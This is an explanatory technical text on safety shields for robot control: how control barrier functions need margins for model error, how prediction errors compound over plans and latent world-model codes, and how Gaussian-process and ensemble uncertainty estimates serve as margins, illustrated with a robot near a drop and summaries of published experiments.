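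Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, state the version with a margin c:

h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − γ) h(current state).

To choose c, the designer needs a second number, L, which is the most that h can change per unit of error in the state. If the prediction is off by at most ε, the real h is at most L·ε lower than the predicted one. With c = L·ε,

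h(real next state) ≥ h(predicted next state) − L·ε ≥ (1 − γ) h(current state).

If a robot starts with h at or above zero, h therefore stays at or above zero as long as the shield finds a passing action at every step.

If h is just the distance to the drop, L is 1, because a position error of 2 cm changes that distance by at most 2 cm. If the robot can't stop at once, h also has to subtract the braking distance, which depends on the predicted speed and so adds another source of error. For a robot that travels at up to 1 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s², a speed error of 2 cm/s changes the braking distance by up to 2 cm. Adding this to the position error doubles c to 4 cm.

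The product L·ε can also be larger than necessary, because an error parallel to the drop counts towards ε even though it doesn't bring the robot closer to the drop. Trakas and colleagues avoid this by measuring the barrier loss, the amount by which the real h falls short of the predicted one. The shield is safe if c is at least as large as every barrier loss. Using data collected while the system runs, they certify a weaker condition, that the probability of the loss exceeding c is below a level the designer chooses. The certificate may be wrong with a small probability, which the designer also chooses.

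### How a 2 cm error becomes a 20 cm buffer

A margin of 2 cm in the condition sounds small. Its effect is easier to see after rewriting the condition. Suppose the designer leaves c out and instead moves the boundary inwards by c/γ, which means replacing h with h − c/γ:

h(predicted next state) − c/γ ≥ (1 − γ) (h(current state) − c/γ).

The right-hand side multiplies out to (1 − γ) h(current state) − c/γ + c. The term −c/γ then cancels on both sides, which leaves

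h(predicted next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(current state) + c.

This is the same as the tightened condition, so tightening by c and moving the boundary by c/γ give the same margin. With ε = 0.02 m, L = 1 and γ = 0.1, a prediction error of 2 cm requires a buffer of 20 cm. A designer who enlarges the unsafe set by 20 cm and also tightens the condition by 2 cm accounts for the same error twice.

The table shows what the shield allows at different distances from the drop.

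| Distance to the drop | Largest predicted approach, no margin | Largest predicted approach, c = 2 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cm | 10 cm | 8 cm |
| 50 cm | 5 cm | 3 cm |
| 20 cm | 2 cm | none |
| 10 cm | 1 cm | must retreat 1 cm |
| 0 cm | none | must retreat 2 cm |

The buffer is ten times the error because errors can accumulate. Without a margin, a robot that ends every step 2 cm closer to the drop than predicted is only guaranteed to satisfy h(next) ≥ 0.9 h(current) − 0.02. Its distance h can keep shrinking toward −0.2, the value at which h = 0.9 h − 0.02, which is 20 cm past the edge. This may be tolerable for a virtual boundary drawn on the floor, but at a real drop the robot falls as soon as h goes below zero.

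Even if the error is zero, a robot with the margin stops 20 cm short of the edge. On a ramp with a drop on each side, it loses 40 cm of width, and if its centre had only 40 cm to move in, it cannot use the ramp. Robots can also stall in front of such places. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (Mousavi, Mestres and Ames, 2026) cites earlier work showing that safety filters can create unwanted resting points.

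Real errors usually lie between these extremes. Suppose each step has an independent error that is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 cm towards the drop and 2 cm away from it. A robot that keeps moving as close to the edge as the shield allows then stays about 20 cm away on average, with a standard deviation of only 2.6 cm. Almost all of the buffer protects against errors that stay in the same direction, such as those from a miscalibrated wheel or a sloping floor. If a designer can measure such a steady error, correcting the model for it will often help more than reducing the random part.

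Raising γ also shrinks the buffer. At γ = 0.5 the buffer is 4 cm, but the robot may then cover half its remaining distance in one step, so the shield intervenes later and more abruptly. Running the shield more often doesn't reduce the buffer needed for a steady error. Halving the step length halves the error per step, but γ must also be about half as large to allow the same speed of approach, so their ratio stays the same.

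### When the assumed bound is wrong

The designer has to pick a value for ε, and the same algebra gives the cost of picking the wrong one. If the margin is based on an assumed bound and the true bound is different, the worst case settles at

h = L × (assumed bound − true bound) / γ.

If the true bound is 2 cm, the robot can go 10 cm past the edge when the designer assumes 1 cm, but stays at least 20 cm away, even with the worst errors, when the designer assumes 4 cm. Each centimetre of error in the assumed bound moves the guaranteed boundary by 10 cm.

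Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2023), in *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty*, develop this idea for systems in continuous time. They replace the condition h ≥ 0 with h ≥ h*, where h* is negative if the margin is too small for the true uncertainty and positive if it is larger than necessary. Their example is a pendulum that a controller has to keep upright while an unknown force of up to 2 newtons pushes it sideways. In simulation, the pendulum left the safe set when the controller was designed for half the true bound, and stayed in a smaller part of the set when it was designed for double. By their formula, the region that the pendulum is certain to stay in is about 29% wider than the safe set in every direction with half the bound, and about 19% narrower with double. A designer can use this formula before deployment to see how much an error in the bound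 would matter.

### Margins that vary with the state

A fixed c is equally strict everywhere, including far from the drop, where a 2 cm error does no harm. Alan and colleagues list several margins that depend on h, including one that applies in full at the boundary and shrinks as h grows. That margin is enough in continuous time, because the state can't leave the safe set without passing through the boundary.

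In discrete time the state can jump between steps, so the margin has to begin slightly earlier. The real next state is safe whenever the predicted h is at least L·ε. The designer can therefore require the predicted h to be at least 90% of the current h and also at least 2 cm. The second requirement is stricter only within about 2.2 cm of the edge. This rule lets the robot come within 2 cm of the edge instead of 20 cm, with the same guarantee that it never crosses.

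With the smaller buffer, the real distance may fall by more than 10% in a step, so the robot can reach the edge sooner and with less warning. The shield also has less room for an error that exceeds ε. A robot resting 20 cm from the drop can withstand a single error of up to 20 cm, but one resting 2 cm away falls after an error of 3 cm. The fixed margin is the better choice when the designer doubts the bound.

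Alan and colleagues also tried a tunable margin on the pendulum. Both the constant and the tunable margin kept the pendulum in the safe set, and the tunable one let it use more of the set. They note that this kind of margin had also improved a controller's performance in experiments with an automated truck.

### Errors that grow over a plan

The 20 cm buffer relies on the shield measuring the robot's position after every step. Some shields instead check a whole plan in advance, and the robot then carries it out without correction. Such a shield predicts the second step from a predicted first step that is already slightly wrong, so the error can grow.

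Let K be the factor by which the model can stretch a difference between two states in one step under the same action. After k steps, the predicted and real states are some distance e apart. In the next step, the model stretches this distance to at most K·e and adds a new error of at most ε. Starting from zero, the error is at most ε after one step, ε + Kε after two and ε + Kε + K²ε after three. After n steps the sum is

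ε (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹) = ε (Kⁿ − 1)/(K − 1).

With ε = 0.02 m, K = 1.1 and n = 10, this gives about 0.32 m. The table shows how strongly the result depends on K.

| Steps without correction | K = 0.9 | K = 1 | K = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 m | 0.20 m | 0.32 m |
| 20 | 0.18 m | 0.40 m | 1.15 m |
| 50 | 0.20 m | 1.00 m | 23.3 m |

For K = 1 the formula divides by zero, but the sum is n·ε. The designer can buffer each predicted position by the error bound for its own step, rather than using the final figure for the whole plan. The first position then needs a buffer of only 2 cm.

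Error bounds for learned models are similar. *Latent Twins* (2025) bounds the error of a model that encodes a state, predicts its code at a later time and decodes the result. The encoder and decoder contribute a term that grows exponentially with the time horizon. According to *mLaSDI* (2025), the growth rate is given by the norm of the dynamics matrix if the learned dynamics are linear. A uniform bound is harder to establish for higher-order polynomial dynamics, because predictions can grow without limit in finite time.

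A shield can keep the buffer small by checking a shorter plan. Before each step, it checks only the proposed action followed by the backup policy, for example three steps of braking that bring the robot to rest. If no action passes the check at the next step, the robot brakes as planned. The shield therefore has to predict only four steps ahead. With K = 1.1, the error is at most 9 cm, compared with 32 cm for the ten-step plan. Replanning helps here because the backup is short. If the robot needed nine steps to brake, the shield would have to predict ten steps ahead, however often it replanned.

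A backup policy that corrects its own errors reduces the buffer further. It steers the robot back towards the predicted path, so differences shrink with each step and K is below 1. The error then stays below ε/(1 − K) however long the backup runs. This bound is 20 cm for K = 0.9 and 4 cm for K = 0.5. The barrier condition works the same way, with 1 − γ in place of K, so it also gives 20 cm.

Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions*, build a margin from such a controller. Their shield keeps track of a reference, the point where the backup controller would bring the system to rest. The margin depends on the current state and this reference, and measures how close the system could come to violating a constraint if the backup took over now and disturbances were as bad as possible. In one version, the shield predicts the undisturbed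 path and surrounds it with a tube that contains every disturbed path. The tube starts with zero width and widens towards a limit proportional to the largest disturbance and inversely proportional to how fast the controller shrinks differences between paths. The shield may change the reference as well as the action. With a suitable setting for how fast the margin may shrink, the shield always has a permitted choice, because it can use the backup controller.

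They tested this on a mass that had to stay within 0.8 m of its starting point, while the unshielded controller tried to move it to 1 m. Disturbances reached a tenth of the available acceleration. A shield without a margin for disturbances let the mass slightly past the limits, and at times no action met its constraints, so the researchers had to relax them. The two robust versions respected every limit without relaxation. The version that used the tube moved the mass faster at first but stopped it farther from the limit than the simpler version, which used an energy-like function. The researchers attribute this to the shape of the tube, which contains deviations that matter little for this constraint. Tighter tubes would let the mass get somewhat closer to the limit.

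### Buffers on learned codes

A shield on a learned world model often has only the latent code to work with. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, show how the argument carries over. They encode the real next state, compare the result with the code that the model predicted, and take the largest difference over all relevant states as ε. The barrier function h now takes a code as its input, and L is the most it can change per unit of difference between codes. Without a margin, h on the real system can fall as low as −L·ε/γ, as it did on the dock. The designer therefore has to move the boundary inwards by at least that much, so the margin grows in proportion to the model's error. (In their notation γ is the error and α is the rate.)

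The scale of a latent code is arbitrary. Doubling every code doubles ε and halves L, so the margin stays the same. To tell which of two world models needs the larger buffer, a designer therefore has to multiply each model's prediction error by its L before comparing them.

Their safety example has two cars that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The researchers chose the code by hand, and it consists of the cars' relative position and the heading of one car. Unmodelled motion of up to 1 unit per second can push the cars together, L is 1, and the rate is 2 per second, so the buffer is 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 units. The shield therefore enforces a distance of 5 units. In simulation, the cars stayed more than 4.5 units apart even though the disturbance always pushed them towards each other.

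For a cart balancing a pole, the researchers learned the code and the model from data. This example concerns stability, but the bound has the same form. The product of L and ε limited how far the system could remain from its target to 3.13 on an energy-like scale. When they computed the effect of the errors directly along trajectories, the limit was 1.93. The product is larger because it assumes the largest error occurs where h is steepest and that this error points in the worst direction.

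The result also requires that no unsafe state produces a code on the safe side of the boundary. Codes often fail to meet this requirement because compression discards information. Suppose that, on the dock, positions between 50 and 80 cm from the drop all produce the same code. Even a perfect prediction of the code then leaves 30 cm of uncertainty about the robot's position. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) adds a second margin for this uncertainty, called the fiber defect. A fiber is the set of states that share a code. The designer picks a reference state for each code, and the defect is the largest amount by which the true h of any other reachable state with that code falls below the h of the reference state. In the dock example, the defect is 15 cm if the reference state is 65 cm from the drop, and zero if it is the worst state, 50 cm away, because the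 barrier function is then already based on the worst case.

If the latent barrier never overstates the safety of the reference states, the two margins add, and the true h is at least −(L·ε/γ + defect). To guarantee that h stays at or above zero, the designer has to move the boundary inwards by the sum and check again that the shield always has a permitted action at the new boundary.

Sometimes no finite margin is enough. Mootz and colleagues construct a system with two coordinates in which the code records only the first. The second coordinate grows exponentially without affecting the first, and safety falls as the second grows. The model predicts the code perfectly, so ε is zero. Yet two runs can produce identical codes and actions while one stays safe forever and the other becomes arbitrarily unsafe, and no calibration or monitoring of the codes can distinguish them. The only remedy is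 an encoder that keeps the missing information.

This failure requires a hidden quantity that does not affect the latent code, grows on its own and can reduce safety without limit. If the quantity shrinks, the defect is finite but can still be large. In a stable version of the example, the latent barrier stays at 0.5 whatever the hidden coordinate does, while the true worst case is 0.1 with strong damping and falls below zero as the damping weakens. For linear systems, the designer can check for the problem once the encoder is fixed, before training a policy or a barrier function. The check finds the directions in which the state can drift without changing the latent code and tests whether safety depends on them.

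Mootz and colleagues also trained 60 encoders for a cart that balances a pole on a track extending 2 m to each side. Half of them had the extra training objective of letting a simple formula recover the cart's position from the code. The researchers excluded one encoder trained without this objective because it let the cart leave the track.

| | Ordinary encoders | Encoders that keep the position |
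|---|---|---|
| Average latent prediction error | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median fiber defect, in metres of track | 1.6 m | 0.06 m |
| Encoders with any usable region left after both margins | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The encoders that supported a usable buffer had the larger prediction error, so a designer who selected a world model for low prediction error would have had no reason to choose them. The rate also mattered because the first margin is inversely proportional to it. At a quarter of the rate, only 3 of the 30 encoders still had a usable region.

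All 59 remaining encoders kept the cart on the track, so the comparison shows how much the designer can guarantee but little about how safely the cart behaved. Both margins were also estimated from samples, and the researchers use them for diagnosis, not as a certificate. Their encoders received the cart's true state as input during training, so a designer working from camera images would first need another way to measure the quantity that safety depends on.

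### Where the error bound comes from

Everything above assumes that ε is known. Trakas and colleagues point out that the model error is typically unknown and depends on operating conditions. A designer can obtain a bound in a few ways, each of which relies on an assumption.

Physical limits are the most direct source of a bound. The designer of the dock robot may know the strongest wind, the steepest slope and the tolerance of the motors, and can compute how far these could move the robot in one step. Such a bound covers only the causes the designer thought of.

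Another way to bound the error is to measure it at many points and assume a limit on how fast it changes between them. Suppose the largest measured error is 1.5 cm, every state and action lies within 5 cm of a measured one on a common scale, and the error changes by at most 1 cm per 10 cm. The error is then at most 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 cm everywhere. Alan and colleagues list several margins of this type, which grow with the distance to the nearest data. The number of points needed rises quickly with the number of dimensions. With four state variables and one action, 20 values of each give 3.2 million combinations, and halving the spacing multiplies that by 32. The limit on how fast the error changes is an assumption about the unknown system that samples alone can't confirm. Lutkus and colleagues estimated their constants on a grid and state that this doesn't formally verify the result.

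A Gaussian process is a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Under assumptions about how smooth the true dynamics are, it can provide a bound on prediction error that varies from place to place.

A low average error on test data does not guarantee a bound, and *What Do Latent Predictive Vehicle Representations Retain?* (2026) notes that a uniform bound is a stronger requirement than a small average test loss. For example, a model that is off by half a millimetre in 999 steps and by 50 cm in the thousandth has an average error of about 1 mm.

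The largest error in a sample is a better starting point, but it isn't a bound either. If a designer has measured 1,000 independent errors and new ones come from the same distribution, the next error has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the largest of them. A shield that runs ten times per second makes 36,000 predictions in an hour, so the designer should expect about 36 such errors, and the sample gives no limit on their size. The fixed 20 cm buffer can absorb many of these if they are isolated and moderate, but not a long run of them, as might happen when the robot drives onto a wet patch that the test runs never crossed.

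New errors may also come from a different distribution, because the shield changes where the robot goes. An agent that presses against the buffer spends much of its time near the drop, where the test runs may have had few samples. Trakas and colleagues describe the problem as circular, since the margin influences the action, which influences the error the margin has to cover. A designer can collect new data with a large margin, but shrinking the margin afterwards lets the robot into places where those data contain few or no samples.

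## Using predicted uncertainty as the margin: Gaussian processes and ensembles

A buffer based on the largest possible prediction error has the same width everywhere, even where the robot has driven many times. Some models also estimate how uncertain each prediction is, and a shield can use that estimate as a margin that grows where data are scarce. A Gaussian process computes this estimate with a formula, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) builds a shield on such a model. Neural networks can handle camera images but have no such formula, so designers usually train several networks separately and measure how much their predictions disagree.

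### How a Gaussian process estimates its uncertainty

Suppose the dock robot drifts towards the drop in each step, by an amount that varies along the edge. A Gaussian process predicts the drift at a point x from drifts measured at other points. It relies on a kernel, a function that specifies how closely the drifts at two points are related. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)),

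where s is the typical size of the drift and the length scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which it changes. The prediction is a normal distribution with

mean = kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y,

variance = s² − kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kₓ.

Here y lists the measured drifts, K holds the kernel values between the measured points, kₓ holds those between x and the measured points, I is the identity matrix and σ is the standard deviation of the measurement error.

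For example, suppose s = 5 cm, ℓ = 1 m and σ = 1 cm, and the robot has measured the drift at only one point, where it was 2 cm. The designer plans for a drift up to the mean plus β standard deviations.

| Distance from the measured point | Mean drift | Standard deviation | Upper end, β = 2 | Upper end, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1.9 cm | 1.0 cm | 3.9 cm | 5.8 cm |
| 0.5 m | 1.7 cm | 2.5 cm | 6.7 cm | 11.7 cm |
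| 1 m | 1.2 cm | 4.0 cm | 9.2 cm | 17.2 cm |
| 2 m | 0.3 cm | 5.0 cm | 10.2 cm | 20.1 cm |

Suppose the robot is half a metre from the measured point, and the agent proposes a move that would leave it 10 cm from the drop if it didn't drift. With β = 2, the shield plans for a drift of 6.7 cm and allows the move. With β = 4, it plans for 11.7 cm and blocks the move. At the measured point both values of β allow the same move, and two metres away both block it.

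The measured drifts y appear in the mean but not in the variance. If the robot had measured a drift of 20 cm instead of 2 cm, the standard deviations in the table would be the same. The margin therefore depends on where the data are, and a surprising measurement widens it only if the designer refits s, ℓ and σ. The margin also depends strongly on the length scale. With ℓ = 2 m, the standard deviation one metre from the measured point would be 2.5 cm instead of 4.0 cm, from the same data.

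### Choosing β

If the designer trusts the normal distribution, the risk limit determines β. A limit of 2.3% gives β = 2, and a limit of 0.01% gives β = 3.7. In the example, the predicted chance of drifting 10 cm or more is about 0.05%.

Theory usually asks for a larger β, because the true drift is a fixed function and the normal distribution is only a device for estimating it. Goodall and Belardinelli cite a standard result under which the band contains the true function at every point and after any number of measurements, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

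β = B + 4σ √(τ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

B is an upper limit on the function's norm, which measures how large and uneven the function is relative to what one would expect from the kernel. τ is the most information that the measurements so far could have given about the function. As data arrive, τ grows and so β does too, but near the data the standard deviation usually shrinks faster than β grows.

In the dock example with B = 2 and δ = 5%, one measurement gives τ = 1.6 and β = 11.5. The shield must then allow for a drift of 13 cm at the measured point and 30 cm half a metre away, so it blocks the move in both places. A norm of at most 2 already limits the drift to 2 × 5 = 10 cm, so with this little data the formula gives a looser bound than the norm assumption alone. The bound is this loose because it has to hold for all points and sample sizes at once, even for the least favourable function that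 the norm allows.

Many designers therefore pick a smaller β. The *SafeOpt* algorithm searches for the best controller settings while testing only those whose band lies on the safe side. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), implementations often set β to 2 because the theoretical value is too conservative to use. This has worked on several systems, but it voids the guarantee. In the paper's tests, the true function left the band in a significant proportion of cases, which could lead the algorithm to test unsafe settings.

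The theoretical formula doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the designer has to know the limit B. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that engineers currently cannot derive B from what they typically know about a system. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates B from data, since a value that is too high makes the algorithm overly cautious and one that is too low can make it unsafe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) adds a safety proof for an algorithm of this type, whose estimates tighten as the number of samples grows.

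A designer can avoid B by assuming that the true function is a random draw from the Gaussian process, but this requires the right kernel settings. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) requires only a range for these settings. It widens the band enough to contain the band for the true settings, wherever they lie in the range, so the wider band can again be conservative.

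### Carrying the uncertainty through a plan

When a shield checks an action together with the backup that would follow it, the uncertainty changes at each predicted step. Goodall and Belardinelli use one Gaussian process per state variable to predict how much that variable changes in a step. The designer has to supply a linear controller as the backup and a region in which it keeps the system safe indefinitely.

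By default, the shield predicts 20 steps ahead. It starts from a normal distribution centered on the measured state, with the spread of the sensor noise. Passing this distribution through the Gaussian process produces one that is no longer normal, so the shield continues with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance, a method called moment matching.

The calculation includes the backup's corrections. Suppose the robot's predicted position has a standard deviation of 4 cm, and the backup removes half of any deviation but adds uncertainty with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The variance of the change in position is then 0.25 × 16 + 1 = 5. Because the change tends to be opposite to the deviation, twice their covariance is −16, and the new variance is 16 + 5 − 16 = 5. The standard deviation therefore falls to 2.2 cm. Leaving out the covariance would give 4.6 cm.

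The shield draws an ellipsoid around each predicted mean, extending z standard deviations in every direction. It allows the agent's action if all the ellipsoids lie in the safe set and the last one lies in the backup's region. Otherwise the backup acts for one step, and the shield then checks the agent's next proposal.

The researchers choose z from the normal distribution, with a default of 3.82 for a risk limit of 0.01% per step. This choice is right for one straight boundary at one moment. But with four state variables, an ellipsoid of that size contains only 99.4% of a normal distribution, and containing 99.99% requires z = 4.85. A designer who reuses the method with several boundaries or a long plan should therefore choose a larger z or divide the risk limit among the checks.

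The per-step limits add up over an episode. At 0.01% per step, the theorem guarantees a safe episode with probability at least 98% over 200 steps and 90% over 1,000. The paper's results table lists a limit of 0.001%, but most of its bounds correspond to 0.01%. The theorem also assumes that the Gaussian processes are well calibrated and the predicted distributions are close enough to normal.

The researchers tested the second assumption with 5,000 samples from the fitted model at each step. The distributions for the pole-balancing task passed most of the tests, while those for the obstacle tasks were measurably skewed at each of the last nine steps of the 20-step plan. The skew was small, but a risk limit of 0.01% depends on the far tail, where on average only one in 10,000 samples falls, and the test used 5,000. The test also compares the approximation with the Gaussian process, so it can't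 show whether the Gaussian process matches the real system.

Simulating many random outcomes would avoid the normal approximation, but certifying a risk of 0.01% with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 simulations per check. For a 20-step plan, the approximation took 1.7 seconds, while even 5,000 simulations took 36 seconds.

The experiments covered ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. The table compares the shield with Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding (DMPS), which used the exact dynamics and ran without noise or disturbances. It also includes two learning algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, that limit violations only on average. The table gives the average return at the end of training, followed by the probability of staying safe where this was below 100%.

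| Task | Gaussian process shield | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 200 | 200 | 200 | 188 (91%) |
| Balance a pole while moving | 31 | 65 | 152 (98%) | 171 (81%) |
| Drive up a hill | 91 | 81 | −30 (99.5%) | 73 (88%) |
| Obstacles, layout 1 | 32.2 | 32.7 | 32.5 | 32.9 |
| Obstacles, layout 2 | 22.9 | 20.2 | 15.3 (94%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Obstacles, layout 3 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 8.6 (90%) | 33.4 (15%) |
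| Obstacles, layout 4 | 15.5 | 11.3 | 8.6 (92%) | 33.4 (0%) |
| Speed limit on a line | 23.0 | 22.8 | 22.9 (97%) | 22.9 (0%) |
| Speed limit on a plane | 23.9 | 24.0 | 24.0 (97%) | 24.1 (7%) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

The Gaussian process shield was safe in every task by the end of training, and in seven of the ten it had or tied for the highest return among the methods that were always safe. Some of these leads are within the noise. In the third obstacle layout, for example, the standard errors were about 6 points. The agent gave up the most return for safety in the moving pole task, where it earned a fifth of CPO's return.

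Early in training, the shielded agents violated the safety constraints in some tasks because the Gaussian processes were not yet well calibrated. The guarantee applies only once they are well calibrated, and the method includes no test for this. On a real dock, the designer would have to collect the first data under a simpler and stricter shield.

The hopping robot's perfect score is misleading. The region where its backup was certain to work was so small that the shield overrode the agent at every step, and the robot earns the 1,000 points for staying upright. A better uncertainty estimate wouldn't have helped this agent much, because the main limitation was the backup.

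### Measuring how far an ensemble disagrees

Exact Gaussian processes become slow with many measurements because the computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Goodall and Belardinelli expect them to become computationally demanding beyond about 20 state variables, and the codes of most world models contain far more. For these models, designers use an ensemble, a set of networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. The networks usually learn similar predictions where data are plentiful, but their predictions can differ elsewhere.

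*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common measure of disagreement, the average squared distance of the members' predictions from their mean:

u = (1/M) Σ ‖fₘ − mean‖²,

where M is the number of members and fₘ is the prediction of member m. If five members predict that the robot will end up 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 cm from the drop, the mean is 12, u is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.4 cm.

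A shield can subtract a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement from the predicted safety value, use the most pessimistic member's prediction, or treat any prediction with high disagreement as unsafe. The table shows each rule applied to three sets of predictions, with a multiple of 2 for the first rule and a disagreement threshold of 5 cm for the last.

| Predicted distances to the drop (cm) | Standard deviation | Mean minus 2 standard deviations | Lowest prediction | Threshold of 5 cm |
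|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 1.4 cm | 9 cm, allows | 10 cm, allows | allows |
| −4, 4, 12, 20, 28 | 11.3 cm | −11 cm, blocks | −4 cm, blocks | blocks |
| 284, 292, 300, 308, 316 | 11.3 cm | 277 cm, allows | 284 cm, allows | blocks |

In the last row, every member predicts that the robot will be almost three metres from the drop, and only the threshold rule blocks the action. Blocking is the better choice if large disagreement means that all the predictions could be badly wrong, but it is unnecessary if they are roughly right. Taking the lowest prediction has a different weakness, which is that adding members can lower it but never raise it. The designer can correct for this by calibrating the safety value on held-out outcomes.

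Plain variance uses only each member's best guess. If each member also predicts how random the outcome is, the designer can separate randomness in the world from a lack of data. Seo and colleagues do this with the Jensen-Rényi divergence, which is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the members' combined prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. The divergence is zero if all members predict the same wide distribution, for example because the wheels slip at random.

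For two members that each predict a normal distribution with standard deviation r and whose means are d apart, their version of the formula reduces to

divergence = −ln( (1 + exp(−d²/(4r²))) / 2 ).

The same difference between means gives a smaller divergence when the members predict more randomness. With means 4 cm apart, the divergence is 0.68 if r is 1 cm and 0.12 if r is 4 cm. The divergence also can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, for two members and 2.3 for ten. When members predict little randomness, the divergence is therefore almost the same whether their means are 10 cm or 10 m apart, so the designer can't convert it into a distance from the drop.

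### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Seo and colleagues train one world model and a separate ensemble of small networks, rather than an ensemble of world models. A world model learns its latent codes and its predictions together, so an ensemble of world models would have to predict codes that keep changing during training. They first train and freeze the world model, then train five small networks, or ten in the car experiments, to predict the next code from the current code and action. Computing a prediction and the networks' disagreement takes less than a tenth of a second on an ordinary desktop computer.

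The ensemble has to evaluate the code and action together. When the world model predicts an impossible jump to a safe place, the resulting code looks familiar, so a detector that checks only that code can miss the error. In the car task, such a detector led to safe runs from 64% of starting states, compared with 97% for the ensemble.

The shield combines the two kinds of failure in a single score:

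score = min( known-failure score, κ (threshold − disagreement) ),

where κ is a positive constant. The score is negative if the world model predicts a known failure or if the disagreement exceeds the threshold. The safety value of a state is the lowest score on the best path from there, so it is negative if the system can no longer avoid a failure of either kind. The researchers set the threshold by conformal calibration on familiar trajectories, which limits false alarms on familiar data but doesn't bound how many hazards the shield misses.

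In one experiment with the simulated car, the training data contained 1,000 safe runs and no failures. The researchers knew the true safe set, so they could count errors exactly. They also shifted the calibrated threshold by 0.3 in each direction.

| Threshold | Unsafe states accepted | Safe states refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 lower | 3% | 15% |
| As calibrated | 5% | 7% |
| 0.3 higher | 56% | 1% |

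Lowering the threshold roughly doubled the refusals, but raising it by the same amount made the shield accept more than half of the unsafe states. A designer who is unsure of the threshold should therefore choose a lower value and check the refusal rate.

In another experiment, the car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the data included 50 random runs, some of which hit it. Counting high disagreement as failure cut the share of unsafe states accepted from 30% to 5%. When the car started out heading for the obstacle, it stayed safe in 82% of cases instead of 63%. Across all starting states, the safe share did not improve (97% compared with 98%). The benefit also disappeared once the data included 500 random runs, because the world model had learned enough about failures.

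In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The researchers ran each shield from 1,000 starting positions.

| Shield | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and high divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
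| Known failures and high variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Generally pessimistic training | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |

Plain variance prevented slightly more failures than the divergence, but it left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished, probably because it also penalised ordinary randomness. The method in the last row lowers the safety values of actions outside the data without measuring uncertainty. It overrode more than half of all steps and prevented no failures, so a stricter shield does not necessarily protect better.

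On a real robot arm playing Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed in 8% of the replays with the uncertainty-aware shield and in 82% with a shield that used only known failures. These replays measure protection against actions known to be bad, but they don't measure how often the shield would block good ones.

They also trained an agent whose reward was reduced in proportion to the disagreement, as in many methods for learning from recorded data. It failed in 63% of attempts at the block task and in 95% of attempts at a version with varied block sizes, weights and friction. Adding the shield reduced these failure rates to 26% and 36%. With only a penalty, the agent can still choose a highly uncertain action if the reward is large enough, whereas a threshold blocks that action regardless of the reward.

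### When the members agree and are wrong

A margin based on predicted uncertainty also fails when the floor is wet and the input doesn't show it. If every training run was on a dry floor, all the networks in an ensemble will agree on a braking distance that is too short. A Gaussian process has the same problem. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which deals with networks that replace engineering simulations, notes more generally that members with highly correlated predictions give a narrow uncertainty even if their shared prediction is wrong.

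The size of the disagreement can also depend on choices unrelated to the data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses linear models with more parameters than data points. Training changes the weights only in directions that the data cover, so the disagreement in other directions comes from the random starting weights. Doubling the scale of those starting weights quadruples the variance in the uncovered directions.

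Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured this problem on a published world model of a four-legged robot with an ensemble of five. The ensemble's disagreement ranked predictions well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with error at 100 steps. But the disagreement was far too small, since only 4.6% of the true values lay within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with about 68% if the spread were correct.

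One reason was that the members shared most of their network. Another was that the software started every member's next step from the ensemble's average prediction, so their differences couldn't build up. Letting each member continue from its own prediction raised the figure to 33%. Rescaling the spread on held-out data corrected the one-standard-deviation band but not the two-standard-deviation band, which a shield depends on. The test covered one robot with one gait. Still, it suggests that a designer can use disagreement to rank predictions but shouldn't multiply it by β as if it were a standard deviation.

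Disagreement can fail even to rank predictions by their error away from the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found that the correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when actions came from the task policy and 0.03 when they were random. This matters because a learning agent tries unusual actions, and an agent trained inside the model also tends to find actions whose predicted outcomes are better than the real ones.

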